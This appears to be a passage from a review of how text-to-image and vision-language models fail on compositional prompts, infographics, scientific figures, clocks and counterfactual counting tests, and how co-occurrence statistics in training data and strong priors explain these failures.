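GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with between three and ten "atoms" each. An atom is one object, attribute, count or relation, so "three pink pigs" has three. One prompt with ten is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". The combinations are random, so most of them are unlike anything in a photograph.

Annotators checked pictures for a subset of the prompts against each atom. The best of the same eight models got every atom right in only 35.8 per cent of its pictures. The models were weakest at spatial relations, counting, and verbs that connect two animals, such as "chasing". They tended to do worse on prompts with more atoms.

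A model can score low on whole prompts and still get most of their parts right. A model that got each atom right 84.4 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 60 per cent of the three-atom prompts and 18 per cent of the ten-atom prompts. Its average over all eight prompt lengths, weighted equally, would be about 36 per cent, close to the observed figure. Real atoms are not equally hard, so this is only a rough guide to what the best model can do.

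To score images automatically, Kamath and colleagues have a VLM judge each atom separately and then combine the answers. When one correct and one incorrect image are picked at random, this method gives the correct one the higher score 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for a method that asks a single question about the whole prompt. They also expect it to stay reliable for longer, though only a later audit can confirm that.

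### Newer models on harder prompts

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) tested more than 20 models, including some released in the months before the paper came out in October 2026. They wrote 801 prompts with AI help and tried to make them as hard as possible. One is for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

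The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every requirement of the prompt. The table gives it for five of the nine skills tested and for all nine together. Nano Banana Pro is Google's model and GPT-Image-2.5 is OpenAI's. For the third column, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. For the fourth, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to draw each picture.

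| Skill | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Scenes that defy common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Text in the picture | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Unstated calculations | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
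| All nine skills | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

The dice are an example of "unstated calculations", where rewriting raised GPT-Image-2.5's score from 6.5 to 55.8. The image model can often draw the right numbers once a language model has worked them out. The strict score for space and perspective fell with rewriting, so those errors probably arise in the drawing itself. Astra's programs did better than the image models on all nine skills, but GPT-4.1 rated their pictures less attractive, at 4.61 out of 10 compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

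OpenAI's image models have scored higher with each release, from 5.2 to 6.0, 10.2 and now 14.9. The prompts were chosen to cause failure, so none of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use. The weaker models' scores may also be too high, because Hu and colleagues leave out any picture in which their checking program can't locate the objects, and this happens more often with weaker models.

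### IGenBench: infographics

People have practical reasons to ask for infographics, and each one contains many details that can be wrong. For *IGENBENCH*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected 600 infographics, covering 30 chart types, from 42,315 published examples from sources such as Statista and Visual Capitalist. A multimodal model described the layout of each one and extracted its data. People corrected its mistakes, and the description and data together became a prompt.

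A language model then turned each sentence of the description into a yes/no question, such as whether the title has the right wording. Further questions covered three requirements that a prompt may leave implicit: the chart includes all the data and nothing extra, the items are in the right order, and the sizes match the numbers. The 600 prompts have 5,259 questions in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question from the generated picture, and anything ambiguous or only partly right counted as a failure.

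The test covered ten image models. Nano Banana Pro passed 90 per cent of the checks, but only 49 per cent of its infographics passed every check. The corresponding figures were 61 and 6 per cent for Seedream 4.5, and 55 and 12 per cent for GPT-Image-1.5. Each of the other seven models passed fewer than half of the checks, and at most 2 per cent of its infographics passed every check.

| What the check covers | Average of ten models | Nano Banana Pro |
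|---|---|---|
| Data completeness: all items, none added | 21% | 84% |
| Data encoding: sizes and positions fit the numbers | 26% | 86% |
| Order of the items | 27% | 90% |
| Data marks, such as bars and points | 35% | 87% |
| Annotations and number labels | 40% | 93% |
| Axes and scales | 40% | 93% |
| Legend | 46% | 96% |
| Chart type | 49% | 92% |
| Title and subtitle | 54% | 98% |
| Decoration | 66% | 94% |
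| All checks | 39% | 90% |
| Infographics with no failed check | 7% | 49% |

The models did best on decoration and worst on the data, which is usually the reason for making an infographic. The 21 per cent figure for completeness is an average that includes some very weak models, and the best model passed four times as many of those checks.

The gap between 90 and 49 per cent follows largely from the number of checks. There are 5,259/600, or about 8.8, for each infographic. If errors were independent, the share with no failed check would be

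0.9^8.8 ≈ 0.40

Nano Banana Pro fails an average of 0.88 checks per infographic, but 49 per cent of its infographics have no failures. The rest have about 1.7 each, compared with 1.5 if errors were independent, so errors cluster in the same infographics to some extent. The clustering is much stronger for GPT-Image-1.5, where 12 per cent of infographics are free of errors, compared with about 0.5 per cent if errors were independent.

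Differences in difficulty probably explain most of this. Accuracy was lower for prompts with more data, and it also varied by chart type, averaging 53 per cent on pie charts and 25 per cent on bump charts, which show how rankings change over time. A model is therefore likely to pass every check on an easy infographic and fail several on a hard one. Within a single model, the correlation between any two types of error was at most 0.21, so one type is only a weak sign of another.

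The judge's mistakes affect the share of wholly correct infographics more than the share of checks passed, because one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole infographic. If a judge wrongly rejected 2 per cent of correct details, about 16 per cent of perfect infographics would fail. Gemini disagreed with human annotators on 2.5 per cent of the checks on titles and on completeness, and on 12 per cent of the checks on data encoding, where it mostly missed errors. Missed errors raise the share of infographics judged wholly correct, while wrong rejections lower it, so the 49 per cent figure could be too high or too low.

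Tang and colleagues found no sign that Gemini's scores favoured Nano Banana Pro, which is also a Google model. On a sample of the prompts, Gemini gave it 89 per cent, while judges from two other companies gave it 91 and 92. On 100 infographics published after December 2025, most models scored about the same as before, but GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 52 to 29 per cent, possibly because its training data had included some of the original infographics.

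### Scientific figures

Scientific diagrams are less decorative than infographics and depend more on showing logical relations correctly. If a drug blocks a protein, a diagram that shows it activating the protein is wrong, however well drawn. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) sets out 32 tasks, each with a list of the labels, components and relations that a correct figure must contain. The published results come from a pilot on eight of these tasks, in which three systems each drew two pictures per task. Scores run from 0 to 1.

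| | SciDraw AI | Qwen-Image | Ideogram v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, legible labels | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Right components and relations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Clear structure | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Conventions of the discipline | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Overall | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

SciDraw AI is a platform for scientific illustration that adds its own instructions to the user's prompt. The other two are general-purpose models, and Chen concedes that stronger models of this kind can match a specialised system on several types of figure. The pilot is weak evidence for the size of the differences because it has 16 pictures per system and no human ratings yet. GPT-4o and Gemini judged the last three dimensions, and the correlation between their scores was only about 0.6.

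The scores for labels may be too high. The program counts a label as found if no more than about 30 per cent of its characters are wrong. One picture had "mTJRC1" where the task required "mTORC1", a protein complex. Only one of the six characters is wrong, so the label would count as found, with a small deduction for spelling. The pilot also used a VLM to read the labels, and VLMs sometimes read a misspelt word as the correct one, as they did with the altered "MOTEL" sign.

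Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SciDiagBench*, set a task closer to real use. They give an AI agent a whole paper, a caption and the shape of the figure, and the agent has to produce the diagram. The benchmark has 165 published diagrams of 11 types, such as timelines, experimental set-ups and diagrams of mechanisms. It leaves out plots, tables and chemical structures, which specialised software draws better. A judge model rates the new diagram and the original side by side without knowing which is which, and the score is

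new / (new + original)

so that 0.5 means equal quality. A diagram that earned 6 points against 8 for the original would score 0.43.

To check the judge, the researchers had three doctoral students compare 110 new diagrams with the originals. The agent that made the diagrams used GPT-5.4 to read the paper and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, to draw. The researchers removed five pairs on which the students' preferences conflicted. In the remaining 105, the students preferred the original 70 times and the new diagram 35 times. The preference was strong in 24 of the 70 and six of the 35. The students judged overall quality, so these results don't show how many of the new diagrams were free of errors. Across the four agents that Wang and colleagues tested, the main weaknesses were complicated networks of connections and precise drawings of concrete objects.

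Another test gives a more favorable result for the same image model. In *SciFig*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three VLMs answer 50 yes/no questions about a paper's method using only a figure. Figures by Nano Banana Pro scored 7.0 out of 10, and the authors' own figures scored 6.4. The image model is unlikely to have understood the methods better than the authors did. Its figures probably scored higher because they spell out more of the text, while authors leave out what they think the reader doesn't need.

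### Garbled pictures and clean ones

The misspelt "mTJRC1" comes from a diagram of a cell-signalling pathway in Chen's pilot. A biologist would reject the images from Qwen-Image and Ideogram v3 at a glance. Qwen-Image's resembled a diagram but had garbled and duplicated labels, and Ideogram v3's was a decorative abstract picture with no labels.

Reversed arrows and invented entities are harder to notice, because the drawing can be sharp and every word correctly spelt. Chen lists both as types of error, giving the example of inhibition drawn as activation, but doesn't report how often they occur. Wang and colleagues warn that VLM judges can also miss such errors and overrate a diagram with a clear layout but faulty logic, so they score layout separately from logical accuracy, and each element's appearance separately from its factual content. The distinction also matters in practice because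 AI-made figures have already appeared in published papers.

The IGenBench results suggest that garbled text becomes less common as models improve, but content errors persist. Nano Banana Pro got 98 per cent of titles right, against an average of 54 per cent, but it still failed 16 per cent of the checks on data completeness. In one test, models had to draw a chart of the 15 most visited websites, with a circle for each. Seedream and Qwen-Image produced garbled text and put the sites in the wrong order. Nano Banana Pro drew 16 circles and gave some of them the wrong colour. A reader without the original data would probably not notice the extra circle.

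In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* (April 2026), Gary Marcus examined a labelled diagram of a bicycle that someone had sent him as evidence that the new system had overcome his earlier criticisms. The diagram impressed him at first, but on closer inspection he found errors in the labels. The label for the seat stay, a part of the frame, pointed to the rear brake. The label for the rear brake pointed to the large gear on the back wheel, and a label for a spoke pointed to empty space. Marcus suggests the system had combined the position of a modern disc brake with a drawing of an older type of bicycle. When he asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, the resulting image had a gear mechanism inside the back wheel and a rear handlebar shaped like a saddle.

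This evidence is anecdotal because Marcus discusses only two pictures, one of which reached him because it looked like a test of his views, and doesn't say how often the system gets a bicycle right. He also admits that the average person couldn't draw the tandem. The errors fit his explanation that the system doesn't understand how the parts work, but they would also fit a simpler one, that it doesn't place labels accurately.

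The system was probably GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-Image-2.5. Larger tests give a better idea of what such models can do. On GenOlympiad's difficult prompts, the strict score for text rose from 20.8 with the older model to 30.4 with the newer one. The score for symbolic drawings such as circuits rose from 17.5 to 20.5, and the score for physical consistency from 6.1 to 8.1. The newer model therefore still fails most prompts that require both a clean drawing and exact content.

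Scores are much higher on less extreme tasks. *DisciplineGen-1M* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GenExam, a set of drawing tasks from ten academic subjects. With partial credit, GPT-Image-2 scored 93.8 out of 100 overall and 96.5 in engineering. Hu and colleagues cite a strict score of 74.6 per cent for the same model, so about one picture in four contained at least one error.

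## How do correlations in the training data lead to mismatches?

Many of the errors in the last two sections replace something unusual with something ordinary. VLMs missed that a skateboard had no wheels, and image models did badly on scenes that defy common sense. The usual explanation is that models learn from captioned pictures which things go together, and rely on those patterns even when a picture or prompt departs from them. Part of this explanation can be tested, because some training sets are public and anyone can count the words in their captions.

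### Pointwise mutual information

A plain count of how often two words share a caption is misleading, since two common words will often meet by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the actual rate with the rate that chance would produce:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

In an invented set of one million captions, "keyboard" appears in 2,000, "mouse" in 3,000 and both together in 1,200. If the words were unrelated, we would expect 0.002 × 0.003 × 1,000,000 = 6 captions with both. The count is 200 times higher, so the PMI is ln 200, or about 5.3. If "giraffe" also appears in 3,000 captions but shares only one with "keyboard", we would again expect six by chance, and the PMI is ln(1/6), or about −1.8. "Giraffe" is exactly as common as "mouse", so if a model does worse at depicting a giraffe with a keyboard than a mouse with a keyboard, the frequency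 of the individual words can't be the reason.

PMI is minus infinity for two objects that never appear together, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) sets the PMI of such pairs to 0, the value for pairs that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. It finds trick questions for VLMs by adding up an absent object's PMI with each object in the picture. A high total means that the absent object would fit the whole scene. POPE's adversarial questions use a similar idea, but with plain counts of how often objects appear together, which favour objects that are common everywhere.

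### Do unusual pairs confuse CLIP?

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether a CLIP model recognises an object, such as a broom, less often when it is shown beside something it seldom appears with in the training data. They calculated PMI for the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images that imitates the private set used to train OpenAI's CLIP. From these words they drew 200,000 pairs, ranging from words that often appear together to words that never do. One word in each pair names a class in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and the other names something else that a picture can show. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image model FLUX.1-dev generated an image from it.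 The CLIP model, which was trained on LAION-400M, then had to pick the right ImageNet class.

Accuracy correlated with PMI (r = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the 5 per cent of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5 per cent with the lowest. Using larger CLIP models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

The correlation of 0.97 must describe averages over many pictures with similar PMI, because each single answer is either right or wrong. If accuracy is around 50 per cent and changes by 14 points across the whole range of PMI, the correlation for single pictures is below 0.1, so PMI predicts poorly whether any one answer is right.

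The synthetic pictures are a possible confound. FLUX also learned from training data, and it may draw a rare combination badly or leave part of it out. If CLIP then misses the object, the error is FLUX's. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes the rejection rates for its unusual pictures, generated by Google's Gemini, as consistent with a preference for familiar configurations, although some of the rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or of poor quality. Qu and Xie found FLUX's pictures realistic even for rare pairs. Their 14-point gap is a relative difference of 30 per cent, so missing objects alone could explain it only if FLUX left the target out of roughly a quarter to a third of the rarest pictures. That seems too many, but people judged about a quarter of FLUX.1-dev's pictures wrong on GenEval's simple prompts, so drawing errors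 may well account for some of the gap.

A second experiment largely avoids the problem. Qu and Xie took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a generated picture of another object, at most a tenth of the size, at a random spot. Accuracy still correlated with PMI (r = 0.75), and the gap was 10 points. The target object is the same in every version of the photograph, so the pasted object must be changing CLIP's answer. It is unclear whether objects rarely seen with the target lower accuracy or familiar ones raise it. For example, if FLUX draws part of a dog along with a leash, CLIP has a second dog to recognise, which would produce the same gap.

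### From CLIP to LLaVA

Since many VLMs contain CLIP's image encoder, they could inherit the weakness. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of questions about photographs and calculated the average PMI of the words in each question and its correct answer. Accuracy was 15 points higher for the 5 per cent of questions with the highest PMI than for the 5 per cent with the lowest, both on questions about text in the picture (r = 0.70) and on general open-ended questions (r = 0.62). On yes/no questions the gap was only 4 points. The standard version of LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, had gaps of 10 points on the text questions and 13 on the open-ended ones. These gaps appeared even though the PMI values still came from LAION-400M, so that dataset and OpenAI's training data probably contain much the same pairs.

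Some of this may come from the language model rather than the image encoder. If a question and its answer contain words that often go together, the language model can guess the answer without using the image, as models did on many of the benchmarks discussed earlier. A high PMI would then raise accuracy even with a perfect encoder.

Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when the concepts in a question often occur together, whatever the picture shows. The rate of "yes" answers rose with PMI (r = 0.77), but they measured it only on questions where "yes" was correct, so better recognition of familiar pairs would produce the same result. Separating the two explanations requires questions whose correct answer is "no", which make up half of POPE. InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE was 14.3 points lower when the absent objects were plausible than when they were chosen at random. If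 its accuracy on questions about present objects was the same in both cases, the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed was about 29 percentage points higher when they were plausible.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the size of these gaps may be different in newer VLMs. But the problem persists in newer models, which still make errors on ReactBench's edited pictures.

### Rare objects and new combinations

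Qu and Xie used PMI to set aside the effect of single-word frequency, which is large in its own right. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied it with 34 models, 5 training sets and 4,029 concepts. They counted a concept only where it appeared in the caption and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. Performance rose in a straight line with the *logarithm* of the count:

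performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Suppose a model recognises a concept 40 per cent of the time after 1,000 examples and 50 per cent after 10,000. Reaching 60 per cent would take 100,000 examples, and reaching 70 per cent would take a million. Most concepts are rare in every training set the researchers examined, so a model will be weak on most of them.

Models still did better on frequent concepts after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million. This suggests that the trend is not due only to larger training sets containing near-copies of the test images. The trend also held for a training set made up entirely of synthetic images and captions, which makes it less likely that models do better on concepts common on the web just because those concepts are easier to recognise.

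The evidence is weaker for the 24 text-to-image models in the study. The main results for these models use an aesthetic score, which measures how attractive a picture is, not whether it matches the prompt. Udandarao and colleagues found similar trends with CLIP's similarity score and with human ratings. The human ratings matter more, because CLIP itself does worse on rare concepts and may give a correct picture of one a low score.

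Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about combinations. They used real photographs and kept only test cases whose objects never all appear together in the training set, though each appears there separately. CLIP had to match a caption to its photograph, or the reverse, and succeeded if the right one was among its top ten choices. When searching by caption, it did about as well on new combinations as on known ones. When searching by photograph, it did slightly worse on the new ones. In both directions, the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success. For one object with 100 examples and another with a million, that mean is √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000, so a single rare object lowers the predicted success for the whole combination.

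This design rules out memory of the exact combination and avoids synthetic test pictures, but it doesn't isolate unusual pairs. A photograph with ten objects counts as new if no training picture has all ten, even when every pair among them is common. Between 89 and 98 per cent of the searches by photograph counted as new. Finding a picture is also easier in one respect, because one distinctive object may be enough to single it out from a few thousand others.

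The two results are therefore compatible. CLIP can handle new combinations of known objects, as Wiedemer and colleagues conclude, and still recognise an object less reliably next to an unlikely neighbour. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only whether the model identifies which objects are present. They expect it to be harder to predict how well the model matches attributes to objects when there are several.

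### Why word order gets little attention

CLIP learns by matching whole captions to whole images. As the example of the cup and the book showed, a batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in how the same things relate, so learning word order does little to reduce the model's loss. For a rough calculation, consider a photograph of two brown dogs and a black cat in a batch of 32,768 pairs. A model that gives every caption equal probability has a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Recognising "dog", "cat", "brown" and "black" removes nearly all of that loss, because hardly any other caption contains all four words.

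Word order matters only if the batch also contains "two black dogs and a brown cat". If one caption in ten million has these words the other way round, about one batch in 300 will include such a caption. In those batches, a model that ignores word order splits its probability between the two captions and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Averaged over all batches, the loss is about 0.002. Training pushes hardest on the largest losses, so it does little to correct this one.

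Captions that don't match their images make the problem worse. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts often appear in the caption but not in the image, or the other way round. A model can't learn which object is brown, for example, from a caption that doesn't describe the picture.

Winoground, a test by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), has pairs of pictures whose captions use the same words in a different order. Random guessing picks the right caption for both pictures a quarter of the time, and none of the models they tried did much better. In the same year, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues described VLMs as behaving like "bags of words". They showed that a model could do well on the standard retrieval tests without using word order, so high scores on them did not rule out this weakness. When they added captions with swapped words to the training batches, scores on word order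 improved, as the calculation above would predict.

Later work made the improvement look smaller. In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues showed that many of the swapped captions in such tests are clumsy or make no sense. A language model can reject them without seeing the picture, and a VLM trained on similar captions may learn to do the same. Qu and Xie add that it is still unclear how training data affects scores on such benchmarks.

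The weakness can affect both image-to-text and text-to-image generation. LLaVA's language model processes word order, but it can't recover which animal was brown if the image vectors don't preserve that information. Stable Diffusion takes a separate vector for each word from CLIP's text encoder, so more information about word order may survive, but CLIP's training did little to train the encoder to represent it.

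### Clocks at 10:10

Advertisements nearly always show watches at 10:10, a setting associated in experiments with a more positive emotional response. Image models appear to have learned a similar pattern. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks without specifying a time. In 67 per cent of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10.

He then asked the 20 most recent models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, all three clocks were correct to within five minutes in 34 per cent of pictures. When it instead described the position of each hand in words, the figure was 30 per cent. Adding a simple drawing of the three dials to that description raised the figure to 75 per cent. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

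| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time was given | Correct pictures, time in digits | Correct pictures, with a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
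| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Some current models have solved the problem, while others ignore the requested time completely. MAI Image 2.5 and Flux.2 Max set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave the time in digits, described it or left it out. The sample for each model was small, but a repeat on a second platform, with 12 of the same models and twice as many pictures from each, gave similar rates. AI models read the clocks, and the two main readers agreed on 96 per cent of them, but no person has yet checked a sample of those matching readings.

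The table also shows that a model can have a strong default without failing to follow the prompt, and vice versa. Seedream 5 Pro draws 10:10 almost every time when the prompt doesn't specify a time, yet it draws other times correctly on request. Ideogram 4.5 has little tendency to draw 10:10 but still gets the requested times wrong. When the prompt gave the time in digits, the 20 models got 309 of 540 clocks wrong, and 136 of those, or 44 per cent, showed 10:10. The default can't account for the other 56 per cent. Some of these had the correct angles on the wrong hands, the same kind of mix-up as black dogs and a brown cat.

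Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found the same default to 10:10 in other tests. Although the requested times varied, 10:10 was the most frequent result for four models, making up 26 per cent of the readable clocks from Flux.1 and 48 per cent from Flux.2. By a stricter standard, fewer than 1 per cent of clocks from four older models had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. A clock set at random would meet that standard about 0.3 or 0.4 per cent of the time, so the requested time had practically no effect on where these models placed the hands.

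In an early trial by Cazzaniga, six pictures had the requested time printed on the dial, for instance in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. These models evidently reproduced the digits but failed to convert them into positions of the hands.

### Wine glasses and people

The full wine glass is a better-known example with weaker evidence. OpenRouter's *All benchmarks*, a company's page of test prompts, says that nearly every wine photograph in the training data shows a glass about a third full, so models draw that by default. This is plausible, but the page gives no count. In 2025 the data-labelling company Rapidata tried the prompt "completely full wine glass" on several models. Its *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* reports that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, while GPT-4o's glasses were almost full and sometimes full to the brim. A user in the OpenAI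 forum thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT* considered the problem solved once OpenAI had replaced its older model, DALL-E. None of these sources gives a success rate, so we can't tell how often today's models fail.

Social stereotypes are harder to score than clocks or glasses because the researcher has to choose a standard to compare the pictures with. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied them in *Stable Bias*, partly by comparing generated pictures of people in different professions. As with the doctor in the white coat, the bias shows only across many pictures. Its size depends on whether the researcher compares them with people actually in the profession, the training data or an even split.

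### What happens when the training data change?

All the evidence so far about training frequency is correlational. Cazzaniga says his study doesn't test whether the 10:10 pattern comes from the training photographs. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with the usual pairings and once with different ones. This is very expensive at full scale, so researchers have instead given existing models extra training.

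Qu and Xie trained CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects, covering a range of PMI, and the accuracy gap on new photographs of this kind fell from 10 points to 1. This is what we'd expect if the lack of unusual pairings had caused the gap. But on their 200,000 synthetic pictures, the results were almost the same as after equivalent training on unedited photographs. CLIP may have learned only to ignore small pasted rectangles, which wouldn't help when an unusual object is properly part of the scene. Qu and Xie suggest that the two sets of pictures test different aspects of the model.

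The experiment by Güzelant and colleagues counts against the simplest explanation, that the model fails only because its training data contain too few clocks showing times other than 10:10. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 extra training on 10,406 pictures of clocks that covered 712 of the 720 possible times, with 10:10 less common than the average time. Accuracy still stayed below 1 per cent when the prompts gave the time in words or digits.

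They had much more success when they replaced two words of the prompt with vectors calculated from the angles of the hands, with each angle θ given as the pair (sin θ, cos θ). For 6:50, the hour hand is at 205 degrees and the minute hand at 300. After training on the clock pictures with these vectors, the model drew between 63 and 78 per cent of clocks correctly, depending on which program read them. The comparison with ordinary text isn't entirely fair, because this version also learned from boxes marking where each hand was. Without the boxes, it drew about 9 per cent correctly, which is still far better than with ordinary text.

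The pictures a model has seen are therefore only part of the problem, at least for clocks. The model must also connect the words to the geometry, and more pictures don't automatically make it do so. The original training data may still contribute, because ten thousand clocks are few compared with the images Stable Diffusion had already seen, and the researchers left its text encoder unchanged. Low accuracy also doesn't show whether the hands were still at 10:10. The extra training may have removed the bias toward that time without teaching the model to set the requested one.

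Rapidata tried to get Stable Diffusion to draw full wine glasses without using new photographs, reasoning that few pictures of full glasses exist. The model drew pairs of pictures, and people or GPT-4o chose the better one in each pair according to a list of criteria. After 12,800 pairs, its glasses looked much more like full ones. A default can evidently shift without real examples of the alternative, although Rapidata sells this kind of human feedback and published sample pictures without a success rate. In a run with a different training method, the glasses were full to the brim, but the liquid looked more like beer.

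## Why does a model follow expectation when the image or prompt says otherwise?

Training data can explain why a VLM expects a dog to have four legs. If the model still answers "four" when shown a picture of a dog with five legs, that expectation has outweighed the picture. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with new evidence, shows how this can happen even when the evidence clearly favours the right answer.

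### Weighing a prior against a picture

Suppose that, before it processes the picture, a model gives four legs a probability of 0.95 and five legs a probability of 0.05. The evidence in the picture then favours five by 10 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(five | picture) = (0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.5 / 1.45 ≈ 0.34

The picture has raised the probability of five from 5 to 34 per cent, but four is still more likely, so greedy decoding will output "four" every time. The answer changes only when the evidence favours five by more than 19 to 1, the ratio of the two priors. At 1,000 to 1, the probability of five would be 98 per cent.

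This formula models a VLM's behaviour. The VLM need not store a prior of 0.95 or carry out the multiplication internally. The formula is useful because it separates three possible faults: the prior may be too strong, the image encoder may supply weak evidence, or the language model may give too little weight to good evidence.

### VLMBias: animals with an extra leg

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Its benchmark, VLMBias, uses counterfactual images, which are altered to break a familiar pattern. An image model gave 91 animals an extra leg, and people checked the results. Other pictures show an Adidas logo with four stripes, a flag with an extra star or a chessboard with a piece missing. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

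The models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered pictures their average accuracy was 17 per cent, and about 76 per cent of their answers were what one would expect for the unaltered subject. They counted legs correctly 2 per cent of the time. One of the seven tasks raises the average because it consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gets half right. The other six tasks average 11 per cent.

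Poor counting is part of the explanation but can't be all of it, since random miscounts would not match the expected number so often. Models trained specifically to count scored 36 per cent, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, so some of the pictures were hard for people too.

When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose by 21 points to 38 per cent, and the share of expected answers fell from 76 to 35 per cent. A logo cut out from its shoe gives fewer clues to the brand, so the result fits the idea that recognising the scene triggers the prior. But expected answers fell by about twice as much as correct answers rose. Many answers therefore changed from the expected number to another wrong one, so weakening the prior evidently didn't enable the models to count.

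The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors, to count legs from the output of VLMs' image encoders, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoders supply enough information to count the legs, but that the language model may then degrade it. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five tested models are closed and the probe must have used the encoders of other models. A classifier trained for this one task might also detect traces of the editing, or use information in a form that the language model can't use.

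### CounterCount: newer models and smaller numbers

The problem persists in models released in 2026. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the numbers small to make counting easy. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9 per cent of the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones.

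The 16 VLMs tested averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures (96.9 per cent) but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered ones right, while the best open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, got 64.6 per cent. These scores are higher than those on VLMBias, but the two tests use different pictures, so the increase doesn't measure progress.

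When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual count 77 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so if the models had chosen evenly among the three wrong ones, they would have given the usual count only a third of the time. When they had to write the number themselves, the usual count still made up 74 per cent of the errors, so the multiple-choice options do not explain the pattern.

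The models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, and for 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. A missing leg leaves only a gap, without the visible evidence against the prior that an extra leg provides. Models had the same difficulty with the missing skateboard wheels in ReactBench.

How often a model follows expectation also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a test of altered pictures in five fields, GPT-5 followed expectation in 84.5 per cent of the counting questions, 66.3 per cent of the medical ones and 14.5 per cent of the industrial ones.

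### Can the balance be shifted?

Alzahrani and colleagues tried to weaken the prior or strengthen the evidence. The table gives the average change on altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Correct answers | Usual count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
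| Increase attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The picture alone is therefore enough to trigger the expectation, although the language model may still store the knowledge that parrots have two legs.

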